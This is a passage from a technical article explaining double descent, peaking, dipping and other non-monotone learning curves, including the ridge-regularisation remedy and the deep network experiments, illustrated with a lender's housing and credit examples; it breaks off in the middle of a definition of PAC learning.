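Much of the later work studied the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. Fisher's linear discriminant requires the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than features, so the pseudo-Fisher version uses the pseudo-inverse instead. This is equivalent to minimum-norm least squares with the two classes coded as +1 and −1, so its error has the same peak.

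Physicists applied the tools they used for magnets and gases, letting $n$ and $d$ grow without limit and studying the error as a function of $n/d$. According to Loog and colleagues, Opper and three co-workers proved in 1990 that, in particular settings, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as this ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, analysed a linear model learning to imitate another and found an abrupt change from imperfect to perfect generalisation at a ratio of 1. This agrees with the formula above when $\sigma=0$, since the missed signal reaches zero exactly at $n=d$.

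In 1998, Raudys and Duin approximated the error of the pseudo-Fisher discriminant for finite training sets with normally distributed classes. Viering and Loog describe how this approximation splits the error into three sources: the estimated class averages, the directions that the pseudo-inverse leaves out, and the estimated eigenvalues. More data reduces the error from the first two. But below the threshold, every new example adds another eigenvalue to estimate. Many of these eigenvalues are small, and the learner divides by them, so small mistakes in estimating them have large effects.

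The same theory explains an experiment from that year, in which Skurichina and Duin found that adding random, meaningless features could improve the pseudo-Fisher discriminant when $n=d$. In Nakkiran's example with 1,000 sales, adding 200 meaningless features raises $d$ to 1,200 and moves the learner away from the threshold, where the average error is unbounded. The missed signal is then $1-1{,}000/1{,}200\approx0.17$ and the noise contributes $0.01\times1{,}000/200=0.05$, for a total error of 0.22. Deleting features at random would also move the learner off the threshold, but would lose whatever those features explained.

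Most of the early results concern one way of fitting a linear model, and Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with showing double descent in small neural networks and random forests too. Duin's experiments in 2000 included real data and produced curves much like the modern ones. They also included a linear support vector machine, which improved steadily on the same problems, so the peak depends on the learner as well as the data.

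### The Hughes phenomenon

Engineers also use "peaking" for an older result, usually credited to a 1968 paper by Hughes. As the number of features grows while the number of training examples stays the same, accuracy first rises and then falls. The peak here is in accuracy, and the error curve is the classical U. Viering and Loog attribute this result to the curse of dimensionality, the difficulty of learning from a fixed number of examples as the number of features grows.

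A lender on the rising side of Hughes's curve has too many features for its sales, so more sales would help, but a few more would harm a lender just below the threshold in Nakkiran's example. The two effects are related because the unstable fit at $n=d$ can also produce a peak in error when $n$ is fixed and $d$ grows. Error passes through a similar peak as neural networks get larger.

### Ridge regularisation

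The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=\arg\min_b\ \|Xb-y\|^2+\lambda\|b\|^2.$$

We can see why it works by counting the error one direction at a time. Under the minimum-norm rule, a direction that no example covers adds $\|\beta\|^2/d$ to the excess error on average, or 0.001 in Nakkiran's example, because the learner leaves that coefficient at zero. A direction with singular value $\gamma$ adds $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$, which is 1 when $\gamma=0.1$. Measuring a direction that faintly is therefore a thousand times worse than not measuring it at all. The two errors are equal when $\gamma^2=d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, which is 10 here.

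Ridge regression multiplies the estimate along each direction by $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 for directions that the data measure well and close to 0 for those they barely measure. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best penalty for Nakkiran's setting is the break-even value, $\lambda=d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, regardless of the number of examples. With this penalty, each direction adds $\sigma^2/(\gamma^2+\lambda)$ to the error on average, which is never more than the 0.001 that an unmeasured direction adds.

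The peak therefore disappears. If we count unmeasured directions as having singular value zero, adding an example can raise singular values but never lower them, so every term $\sigma^2/(\gamma^2+\lambda)$ falls or stays the same. The proof holds for every $\beta$, every noise level, and every $n$ and $d$, however small. Any fixed penalty larger than the best one also gives an error curve that never rises, though the error is higher.

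For large $d$, random matrix theory gives the excess error with the best penalty as

$$\tfrac12\Big[a+\sqrt{a^2+4\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2}\Big],\qquad a=\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)-\sigma^2.$$

With the penalty, the error in Nakkiran's example is 0.51 at 500 examples, the same as without it. It falls to 0.155 at 900, 0.100 at 990, 0.095 at 1,000 and 0.059 at 1,100. The penalty makes little difference where the original fit was stable, cuts the error tenfold at 990, and still helps above the threshold.

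The lender doesn't know $\sigma$ or $\beta$, so it has to tune the penalty on data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, for each candidate penalty, it fits the formula to all sales but one, predicts the price of the one left out, and repeats this for every sale. It picks the penalty with the lowest average error. Hastie and colleagues show that, for large samples, this penalty does as well as the best one.

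Viering and Loog warn that the pseudo-Fisher discriminant is very sensitive to mistakes in tuning. Nakkiran's example is less sensitive. At 1,000 examples, a penalty ten times too small or ten times too large gives an excess error of about 0.17 instead of 0.095, still far below the original peak. A penalty a hundred times too small gives 0.50. The penalty's order of magnitude therefore matters most, and the right one depends on the units of the features and on the software. Some programs divide the squared error by $n$ before adding the penalty, in which case the best value in this example is $10/n$ and changes with every new sale.

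The scale of the features may also explain why min-max scaling, unlike standardisation, nearly removed the ridge classifier's rising curves in Yan and colleagues' results. They used a fixed default penalty, which has a stronger effect when the features are squeezed into a narrow range.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, a linear true pattern and the same noise level everywhere. Housing data meet none of these assumptions; floor area and number of rooms, for example, rise together. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds for correlated normal features if the penalty takes the correlations into account. The lender could estimate the correlations from data on flats without known prices, which are much easier to collect than sales data. For the ordinary penalty, Nakkiran and colleagues only conjecture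 that tuned ridge regression never gets worse, with numerical checks as support.

One simulation had 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 examples, because the number of examples then roughly matched the number of high-variance features, and again at 30, when it matched the total number of features. Ridge regression with a tuned penalty removed both peaks. In this simulation the best penalty changed with the number of examples, so a lender that tunes it once and keeps that value as its dataset grows may lose the benefit.

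The guarantee can fail when some cases are noisier than others. In one counterexample, 98 per cent of cases involve only the first of two features and have an outcome of exactly 1. The other 2 per cent involve only the second feature, and the outcome is +20 or −20 at random. Ridge regression applies the same penalty to both features, although the first needs almost none and the second needs a very large one. Going from one training example to two raises the expected test error of the best-tuned ridge regression from just under 8.157 to just over 8.179. This disproves a universal guarantee, but the rise is only about 0.3 per cent and occurs in a problem built to produce it, so it gives little reason to avoid ridge regression.

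The evidence from real data is encouraging but covers fewer cases than the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues classified photographs of clothing by passing each image through 500 fixed random features and fitting a linear model on top. With little or no penalty, the error rose as the number of images approached the threshold. With the best penalty, it kept falling as images were added. The best penalty is sometimes zero. Hastie and colleagues found this when there were far more features than examples and a few underlying factors drove both the features and the outcome. Each extra feature is then another noisy reading of the same factors, and the minimum-norm solution needs no penalty. The lender should therefore include very small penalties among those it tries.

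## How larger networks and longer training pass through the same peak

The error of minimum-norm least squares falls again once features far outnumber examples. Belkin and colleagues found the same second descent in random feature models, small neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees, which engineers use on images, speech and text.

### From random features to neural networks

Their clearest curve came from a linear model on fixed random features, like the one that classified clothing in the previous section. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using more and more features. The error on new images fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features and then fell again. At the peak, the model could not classify new digits. With far more features, the error was below its lowest value before the peak.

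They then trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 of the digits. Each network gives ten scores per image, one for each digit, so an exact fit has to match 40,000 numbers. The interpolation threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By the same count, a network would need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many networks trained on ImageNet at the time were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues considered the classical U-shaped curve a better guide to those networks.

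Every model past the threshold has a training error of about zero, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues proposed that they do better because they are smoother. A larger model can fit the same data exactly in more ways, including some that are smoother than any available to a small model, and common training methods tend to end at a smooth one. In their illustration, two models pass through the same ten points, and the coefficients have a scaled norm of about 695 in the model with 40 random features and 159 in the model with 4,000. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a related account, in which larger models with a similar training loss can be more compressible. The smoothness account is well supported for random features, because the training method explicitly selects the smallest coefficients. For networks that train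 all their layers, there is only partial evidence that gradient descent has a similar tendency.

Extra capacity helps only if training favours the right kind of simplicity. In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) fitted polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point gave a terrible result, while one of degree 1,000 also passed through every point but stayed close to the true curve. A reader replied that they had scaled the terms in a way that favoured low degrees, and that with equal scaling the large polynomial overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues tried equal scaling and got a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes, which still had a much lower test error than the polynomial with just enough terms.

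### The experiments in *Deep Double Descent*

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the peak in more modern networks. They used two image networks, the 18-layer ResNet18 and a plain five-layer convolutional network, as well as the Transformer. They varied each network's size by changing its width, the number of units in each layer. They trained the image networks to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They trained the Transformers to translate, using either 160,000 German–English sentence pairs or 200,000 English–French ones.

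Training ran far longer than usual, 4,000 epochs for a ResNet18, so that any network large enough to fit its training data would do so. Many runs also used corrupted labels. With 20 per cent label noise, about one training image in five had a random wrong label throughout the run.

| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer or ResNet18 | None | Usually not | No |
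| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer or ResNet18 | 10 to 20 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer or ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10 to 20 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the error mostly levelled off near the threshold instead of rising. One exception was the five-layer network trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on unaltered images. The peaks in CIFAR-100 and translation show that error can peak as networks grow even without added noise, but every peak over training time in these experiments required it. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that noise strengthens the peak and that some networks show no peak.

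Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a stand-in for any pattern that is too hard for the network. If someone scrambled the labels by a fixed rule that no such network could learn, a perfect classifier could undo the scrambling, but the networks would behave as if the labels were random. This is a good argument that hard problems can produce a peak even when the data contain no mistakes. It gives no reason to expect the peaks on an ordinary, carefully labelled dataset to be as high as those with 20 per cent label noise.

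### Effective model complexity

To put size, training time and data on one scale, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\varepsilon}(T)=\max\big\{n:\ \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\big[\text{training error of }T(S_n)\big]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

They used $\varepsilon=0.1$, so a training error of up to 10 per cent counts as almost perfect. The procedure $T$ includes the network's design, the optimiser and the number of training steps. They hypothesise that raising the effective complexity lowers test error when that complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples $n$. When the two are about equal, raising the complexity may increase the error.

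Suppose the lender trains a network to grade the condition of flats from photographs, and its training procedure can fit about 8,000 photographs almost perfectly. With a training set of 8,000, the network is at the threshold. Widening the network or training it for more epochs would let it fit more photographs, which raises its effective complexity above 8,000. Adding photographs raises $n$ instead and moves the network to the other side of the threshold. For the random features in the previous section, the effective complexity is the number of features, which is why that peak lies at $n=d$.

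The hypothesis suggests where performance may get worse but only weakly predicts whether it will. Nakkiran and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the critical zone is. Inside the zone, their hypothesis allows error to rise or fall. Allerbo and Schön (2026) add in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that effective complexity is often impossible to calculate, especially for very large models, which might fit far more examples than anyone has.

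### How four times the data can fail to help

More data lowers most of the curve of error against model size. It also moves the peak towards larger models, because only a larger model can fit the extra examples. For a network just past the old peak, this shift can outweigh the general improvement and raise the error.

This explains the translation result in the first section. Some Transformers could fit the smaller dataset easily but could only just fit the larger one, so 4.5 times as much data brought them to the new peak. In the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, so four times as many images brought no improvement after full training. Networks well below or well above the threshold did improve.

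A network's margin above the threshold therefore shrinks as its dataset grows. Data augmentation, which trains on shifted and mirrored versions of each image, also moves the peak towards larger networks. If the lender adds augmentation without widening its network, a model that was past the threshold may now be at the peak.

### Why error can rise and fall within one training run

Nakkiran and colleagues tracked the test error of ResNet18s of different widths as they trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise. In the smallest networks, it fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end, it fell and then rose. In large networks, it fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and fell again, a pattern they named epoch-wise double descent. With 10 per cent noise, the final test error could be lower than the first minimum.

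One explanation is that parts of a model learn at different speeds. It is easiest to follow in a linear model with uncorrelated features, where gradient descent learns each group of features separately. Let $S$ be the error from ignoring a group, $V$ the error from the noise that the group eventually fits, and $r$ its learning speed. After training time $t$, the group contributes

$$S\,e^{-2rt}+V\big(1-e^{-rt}\big)^2$$

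to the excess error. The first term is the pattern still to learn, and the second is the noise fitted so far. Each group has its own U-shaped curve, with a late rise that is large only if $V$ is large.

Suppose a fast group contains many weak features, with $S=V=1$ and $r=1$, and a slow group contains a few informative features, with $S=1$, $V=0.1$ and $r=0.01$.

| Training time | Error from fast group | Error from slow group | Total |
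|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| 240 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The total rises while the fast group fits noise and falls when the slow group catches up. Stopping at the first minimum would miss the better model at time 240. Slowing the fast group so that both groups reach their minimum together would be better still, with a total of 0.59. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that research on double descent has produced rules for giving a network's layers different learning rates.

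In this toy model, the rise does not depend on reaching an exact fit, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that their peaks closely followed the interpolation threshold. The difference in speeds may therefore explain only part of what happens in deep networks. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) lists several competing accounts and concludes that nobody fully understands the mechanism.

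### Overfitting, grokking and other shapes

Ordinary overfitting looks the same as epoch-wise double descent until test error starts to fall again. The only way to distinguish them is to train for longer, and in a medium-sized network the error may never come back down.

Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, differs from epoch-wise double descent. A network that groks reaches perfect training accuracy early, but its test accuracy stays poor until much later. In epoch-wise double descent, test performance improves early, worsens and then improves again. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* reports a proposal that links the two through learning speed, with the pattern depending on whether the network picks up rough rules of thumb early or late in training.

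Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking has little practical importance. Most examples come from small algorithmic datasets, such as tables of arithmetic, and the delay before the network generalises shrinks as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers had produced grokking by starting training with greatly enlarged weights. Later work may weaken this argument, since *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* cites a report of grokking in the pretraining of language models. Even so, hoping for grokking is a poor reason to keep training a network that has memorised its data.

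*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) describes another dip, in networks that start from very small weights. Accuracy rises quickly, drops sharply and recovers much later. Training accuracy drops along with test accuracy, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The low point tends to come just as the training loss starts to fall noticeably, so a team watching only the loss would miss the early rise and most of the drop.

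| Pattern | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rises, then falls |
| Epoch-wise double descent | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rises, falls, rises again |
| Grokking | Reaches 100 per cent early | Stays low, then rises late |
| Accuracy well | Rises, drops, recovers | Rises, drops, recovers |

### Whether the second descent depends on how one counts

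In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments on trees, boosting and random features. They argue that the second descent appears because the horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters.

Trees show this most plainly. Belkin and colleagues let a single tree grow more leaves until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. As leaves are added to a fixed number of trees, the error follows a U or levels off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowers it. The double descent curve joins these two curves where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues moved the peak, and even removed it, by switching earlier.

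Curth and colleagues also found two axes in random features, which seem to have only one. When there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the features into $n$ combinations and fitting $n$ coefficients to them. Extra features improve the combinations, but the learner still fits only $n$ coefficients.

Curth and colleagues also proposed a different way to count parameters. These models all predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If $s(x)$ is the vector of weights for a new case $x$, the effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\|s(x)\|^2$ over new cases. A valuation that averages the prices of the $k$ most similar flats has weights of $1/k$ and therefore $n/k$ effective parameters. For the minimum-norm formula with independent normal features, the average of $\|s(x)\|^2$ is the sum $T_n\approx n/(d-n)$ from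 the previous section. With 1,000 sales, that gives about 10,000 effective parameters at 1,100 features, 1,000 at 2,000 features and 100 at 11,000. When they plotted error against this count, the curves became U-shaped again.

Allerbo and Schön object that such a measure is close to being defined by the test error. The objection has force, because noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2\|s(x)\|^2$ to the error at $x$, so the measure rises and falls with the part of the error that causes the peak. Their own measure uses only how similar the model's features are for different inputs, and with it they still find double descent in random feature models and random forests. But they suggest that Belkin and colleagues' result for neural networks may come from a change in the starting weights. Each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above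 it started from random weights.

Belkin and colleagues had run a version in which every network started from random weights. The results varied more between runs, but the peak and the second descent were still clear. The peaks in *Deep Double Descent* don't depend on such a switch either, because Nakkiran and colleagues used the same default starting rule at every width. Curth and colleagues limited their claim to methods other than deep learning, where it is convincing. It is also useful to the lender, which should tune the depth of its trees carefully and add as many trees as is practical.

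### Whether it matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) object more broadly that double descent is generally absent from the main scaling studies of language models and of vision Transformers. They suggest that early stopping and other regularisation may explain this.

Scaling studies of language models likely also show no peak because the models train on so much text, most of it about once, that they never come close to fitting it exactly. This follows from Belkin and colleagues' count for ImageNet. The models stay below the threshold, so a peak would be surprising. The translation networks in *Deep Double Descent* were also Transformers, but they did show a peak when trained for many passes over a small dataset. A lender that trains a modest network for many epochs on 8,000 photographs is closer to the translation experiment than to the scaling studies. A study can also miss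 a peak if the model sizes it tests are too far apart, since Belkin and colleagues found the peak only in a narrow range.

The effect also appears in other tasks. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it in image generators trained on 2,048 photographs of faces, with the peak at the model size where the training loss reaches zero. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) found that reconstructing sea surface temperatures from a few sensors can produce a sharp peak, depending on the method, the noise and the sensor locations. These research experiments show that the peak can occur in varied tasks, but not how often it affects working systems.

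Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, traced much of the peak to relying on one trained network. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise and found the usual peak. They then added random noise to every training step, so that a network kept moving among plausible fits instead of settling on one. When they averaged the predictions of eight such runs, they found no pronounced peak.

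With random labels, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a log loss of $\ln 10\approx2.303$. At the peak, single networks had a loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the recorded label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The averaged runs had a loss of 2.303. The single networks' predictions were confident but based on patterns that did not exist, and averaging removed the confidence. However, the noisy method also penalises large weights, so averaging is not the only difference between the two. When Cheng and Spiegel trained ordinary networks on random labels, averaging 16 of them did not remove the rise.

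### Finding the threshold in a training log

The lender should measure training error at the end of each run, using the unaltered photographs and the training labels. If the error is still far from zero, the network is below the threshold. If the error reached zero early and stayed there, the network is past the threshold. If the error only just reaches zero by the end, the network is probably in the critical zone. To check, the lender can train the same network on half the photographs and on all of them. If training error were near zero on half but clearly above 10 per cent on all, the threshold would be between those two dataset sizes.

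Another check is to repeat the run from several random starting points. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several networks helped a lot near the threshold, which implies that the networks made different mistakes. Large disagreement between repeated runs is therefore another warning sign.

Counting parameters is a less reliable way to locate the peak. For 50,000 images in ten classes, Belkin and colleagues' count puts the threshold at 500,000 parameters. Cheng and Spiegel found the peak for random labels at a width of 14, which is only about 76,000 parameters if their network has the same layout as Nakkiran and colleagues'.

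### What each remedy costs

Early stopping is the least demanding remedy, because it shortens training and needs only some validation data. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, they never saw more data do harm. Early stopping does not always remove the peak in test error as model size grows, which remained for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 without added noise. It can also end a large network's training before test error reaches a second, lower minimum. To check for one, the lender can save the model at the first minimum and let one run continue well past zero training error.

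Other regularisation needs extra runs to tune its strength, and a penalty left at a default strength may not prevent the peaks. One experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues used weight decay, the neural network version of the ridge penalty, and still showed both kinds of peak with 20 per cent label noise, even though they summarise double descent as something that happens without early stopping or regularisation.

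Cleaning the labels lowers the peak, moves it towards smaller networks and improves the model at every size. The lender doesn't know which of its 8,000 photographs have the wrong grade, so someone has to check them all, which takes about 130 hours at a minute each. The lender could start with the photographs whose recorded grades differ most from the predictions of repeated training runs.

Moving well past the threshold takes more computing power for training and for every prediction. Doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better, so the lender should also check the wider network on validation data. If the lender expects to have 30,000 photographs next year, it should choose a width that will still be well past the threshold with that many.

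Averaging several networks is an alternative when one larger network is impractical. Cheng and Spiegel had to average at least 32 ordinary networks to remove the rise in error between two neighbouring widths at 20 per cent label noise. Training and running that many takes 32 times as much computation, so for most teams a wider network or stopping training earlier is the better choice.

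## Which learning methods keep improving with data and which do not

In the last two sections, the error peaks and then falls again with enough further data. In dipping, the expected error reaches its minimum at some finite training set size, and no amount of further data brings it back to that minimum.

### Dipping

*The Dipping Phenomenon* (Loog and Duin, 2012) named this behaviour and showed that well-known linear classifiers can show it even with a single feature. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires that the model class not contain the true pattern and that the learner minimise a surrogate loss that differs from the loss used to evaluate it.

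Suppose the lender predicts default from the number of payments a borrower missed on other debts last year. Half of borrowers missed none, and they all repay. Another 40 per cent missed one and 10 per cent missed twenty, and both of these groups always default. The lender codes repayment as −1 and default as +1, fits a straight line with an intercept by least squares, and predicts default wherever the line is above zero. It measures the classifier's error as the share of borrowers misclassified.

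Any rising line that crosses zero between no missed payments and one classifies every borrower correctly. Least squares finds such a line when the training set includes borrowers who missed no payments and borrowers who missed one, but none who missed twenty. The line is $2x-1$, where $x$ is the number of missed payments. It gives a borrower with twenty missed payments a score of 39, which correctly predicts default but is 38 above the target of 1. Because squared loss penalizes that difference, the average loss over all borrowers is about 144, even though the line makes no classification mistakes.

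With unlimited data, least squares fits a much flatter line, roughly $-0.17+0.07x$, whose average squared loss is only 0.83. This line crosses zero at 2.4 missed payments, so the classifier now labels everyone who missed one payment a safe borrower and is wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

| Borrowers in the training set | Chance that none missed twenty payments | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
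| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

A single borrower gives the learner only one outcome to imitate, so it makes the same prediction for everyone. The next few borrowers help because the training set is then likely to contain both outcomes. After that, more data mainly makes it likelier that someone with twenty missed payments is in the file and flattens the line. (The zigzag arises because a small training set with one such borrower can still give a perfect line, but only if defaulters outnumber the others by exactly one, which requires an odd total.)

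The first condition for dipping holds here even though a straight line can classify these borrowers perfectly, because no straight line equals −1, 1 and 1 at the three points, as zero squared loss would require. If the lender adds a squared term to its formula, the curve can pass through all three points, and the error goes to zero as data accumulate. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) notes that a flexible enough model class removes the problem for many surrogate losses.

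The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, would also work here. It is zero for any score of 1 or more on the correct side. The line $2x-1$ therefore has a hinge loss of zero, and a learner that minimises this loss would learn a perfect classifier.

The hinge loss can still fail on other problems. The squared, hinge and logistic losses are all convex (bowl-shaped), which makes them easy to minimise. Loog and Viering report that Ben-David and colleagues constructed a problem on which every linear classifier trained with a convex surrogate loss converges to the worst possible linear classifier. That classifier's error rate can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the lender would be right almost every time by reversing its predictions.

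Dipping can also come from how a learner searches for a model. Loog and Viering cite an experiment by Frey and Fisher with C4.5, which builds decision trees. The outcome depended on whether an odd or even number of yes-or-no features were "yes", and the test error rose with more examples. A tree can represent that rule, but C4.5 chooses one feature at a time, and no feature on its own gives any information about the outcome.

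Active learning, in which the learner chooses the cases that people label next, also regularly produces dips in performance as data is added. A lender that pays surveyors to value the flats for which its model's predictions are least certain should therefore not assume that more valuations will improve the model. It can compare the model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen flats.

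### When the training loss is the right one

One remedy for dipping is to train the model on the same loss used to evaluate it. The model then approaches the best one in its class as data accumulate, but its expected loss can still rise along the way.

In a very small example from Loog, Viering and Mey, the outcome is always 1. The feature is 0.1 except in one case in 100,000, where it is 1. The learner predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature by a coefficient, with no intercept, and fits the coefficient by least squares. Its predictions are also evaluated by squared loss.

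If the training set contains only common cases, the coefficient is 10. This is exactly right for common cases, but it predicts 10 for a rare one, a squared loss of 81. A rare case in the training set pulls the coefficient towards 1. Because its feature value is ten times larger, it carries as much weight in least squares as 100 common cases. If exactly one of $n$ training examples is rare, the squared loss on each common case becomes

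$$D_n=\frac{0.81}{(0.99+0.01n)^2}.$$

With $p=0.00001$ for the frequency of rare cases, the chance of such a training set is about $np$. As long as $np$ is small,

$$\text{expected loss}\approx 81p+np\,D_n.$$

More data dilutes the rare case, which lowers $D_n$, but it also makes a rare case more likely to be in the training set. The expected loss therefore falls only if $D_n$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, which doesn't happen here until $n=99$. The expected loss rises from 0.00082 with one example to 0.00101 with 99, an increase of 24 per cent, and doesn't return to its starting value until there are about 9,000 examples.

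Loog and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and applied it to linear models trained with the squared, absolute or hinge loss. For every training set size, there is a problem on which one more example raises these models' expected loss, so no minimum sample size guarantees that adding data won't hurt. The problem may differ for each size, so the theorem doesn't imply that the loss on any single problem keeps rising. The theorem covers models without an intercept, but the paper also gives a numerical example in which a model with an intercept gets worse.

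The frequency of one in 100,000 and the outcome that never varies are artificial, but real data can also contain a few extreme cases that greatly influence the formula. A lender's file, for example, may contain thousands of ordinary flats and an occasional mansion.

Chen, Loog and Krijthe (2023), in *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves*, split the expected loss into bias and variance for a version in which one case in 1,000 is rare. The squared bias fell as they added data, but the variance rose by more. They trace this to a mismatch between model and data. If the data had followed a straight line through the origin, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ independent of the feature $x$, the variance of the coefficient would have been

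$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i x_i^2}\Big].$$

Each example adds to the sum, so the variance would fall every time.

In their version, ridge regression with larger penalties made the expected loss fall steadily up to 40 examples, though it started higher. The smallest penalty they tried did not prevent the rise. Loog and colleagues found the opposite effect when the rare case occurred one time in 100. Plain least squares improved steadily there, but adding a small penalty that shrank as the training set grew made the loss curve rise. The guarantee for tuned ridge regression requires the true pattern to be linear, and it is not in either example.

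The absolute loss produces a stranger curve. Suppose one case in ten is rare. Training can now produce only two coefficients: 1, which fits the rare cases exactly, and 10, which fits the common ones. Minimising the absolute loss gives the coefficient whose cases have the greater total weight in the training data, where each rare case counts ten times as much as each common one. A coefficient of 1 is slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.81 against 0.90 for a coefficient of 10.

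In a training set of 11, one rare case produces a tie of ten votes to ten, which Chen and colleagues settle in favour of 1. In a training set of 12, the learner needs two rare cases to choose 1. The chance of choosing the worse coefficient jumps from 31 to 66 per cent, and the expected loss rises from 0.838 to 0.869. The loss then falls until the 23rd example, when the learner needs three rare cases. Chen and colleagues proved that a jump recurs every 11 examples for ever, which is why the curve in the first section's table keeps rising and falling. The jumps eventually become tiny because the chance of choosing the worse coefficient tends to zero.

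### Bayesian learners and the fair coin

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible problem, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If the prior and the assumed form of the data are correct, more data never raises the expected loss averaged over those problems. Viering and Loog derive this from the total evidence theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a decision-maker gets the best expected result by using every observation.

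The guarantee applies to the average over problems and ensures little about any single problem, as the fair coin from the first section shows. The table compares the learner's expected log loss on that coin with the average over all coins in its uniform prior.

| Flips seen | Fair coin | Average over all coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.606 |
| No limit | 0.693 | 0.500 |

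The learner's estimate of ⅔ after one head is exactly right for coins drawn at random from the prior but wrong for a fair coin, and one flip is not enough to identify the coin. The second column falls at every step because the losses on nearly fair coins are smaller than the gains on biased ones.

The lender has only one housing market, so an average over imaginary markets is of limited use to it. Regularisation can produce the same bump in the curve for the same reason. If a penalty pulls a coefficient towards zero and the true coefficient is zero, the first few sales can only move the estimate away from the right answer. The error then rises because the starting estimate happened to be right, so the lender has no reason to change its learner.

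The Bayesian guarantee also needs the assumed form of the data to be correct. Loog and Viering describe an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen in which half the examples followed a Bayesian linear regression's assumptions and the other half all lay at one fixed point, without noise. The noiseless examples violated the regression's assumption that the noise level was the same everywhere, and the squared error had a broad peak as the number of examples grew. Grünwald and van Ommen concluded that Bayes' rule itself was at fault. They reduced each example's influence by raising the likelihood to a power, which made the curves better behaved in their experiments.

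Whether Gaussian processes, a flexible Bayesian form of regression, keep improving with data also depends on whether their assumptions are right. If they are, the squared error averaged over problems falls with every added example, even without averaging over training sets. With wrong assumptions, the error can peak several times as data are added. Loog and Viering report that re-estimating settings such as the noise level as data arrive removed the peaks from one of the worst known examples.

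### Why the usual guarantees allow a rise

Learning theory has long offered guarantees that seem to contradict these examples. The best known is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A class of models $\mathcal H$ is PAC-learnable if some learner $A$ gets close to the best model in the class on every distribution, given enough data. More exactly, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there must be a sample size beyond which

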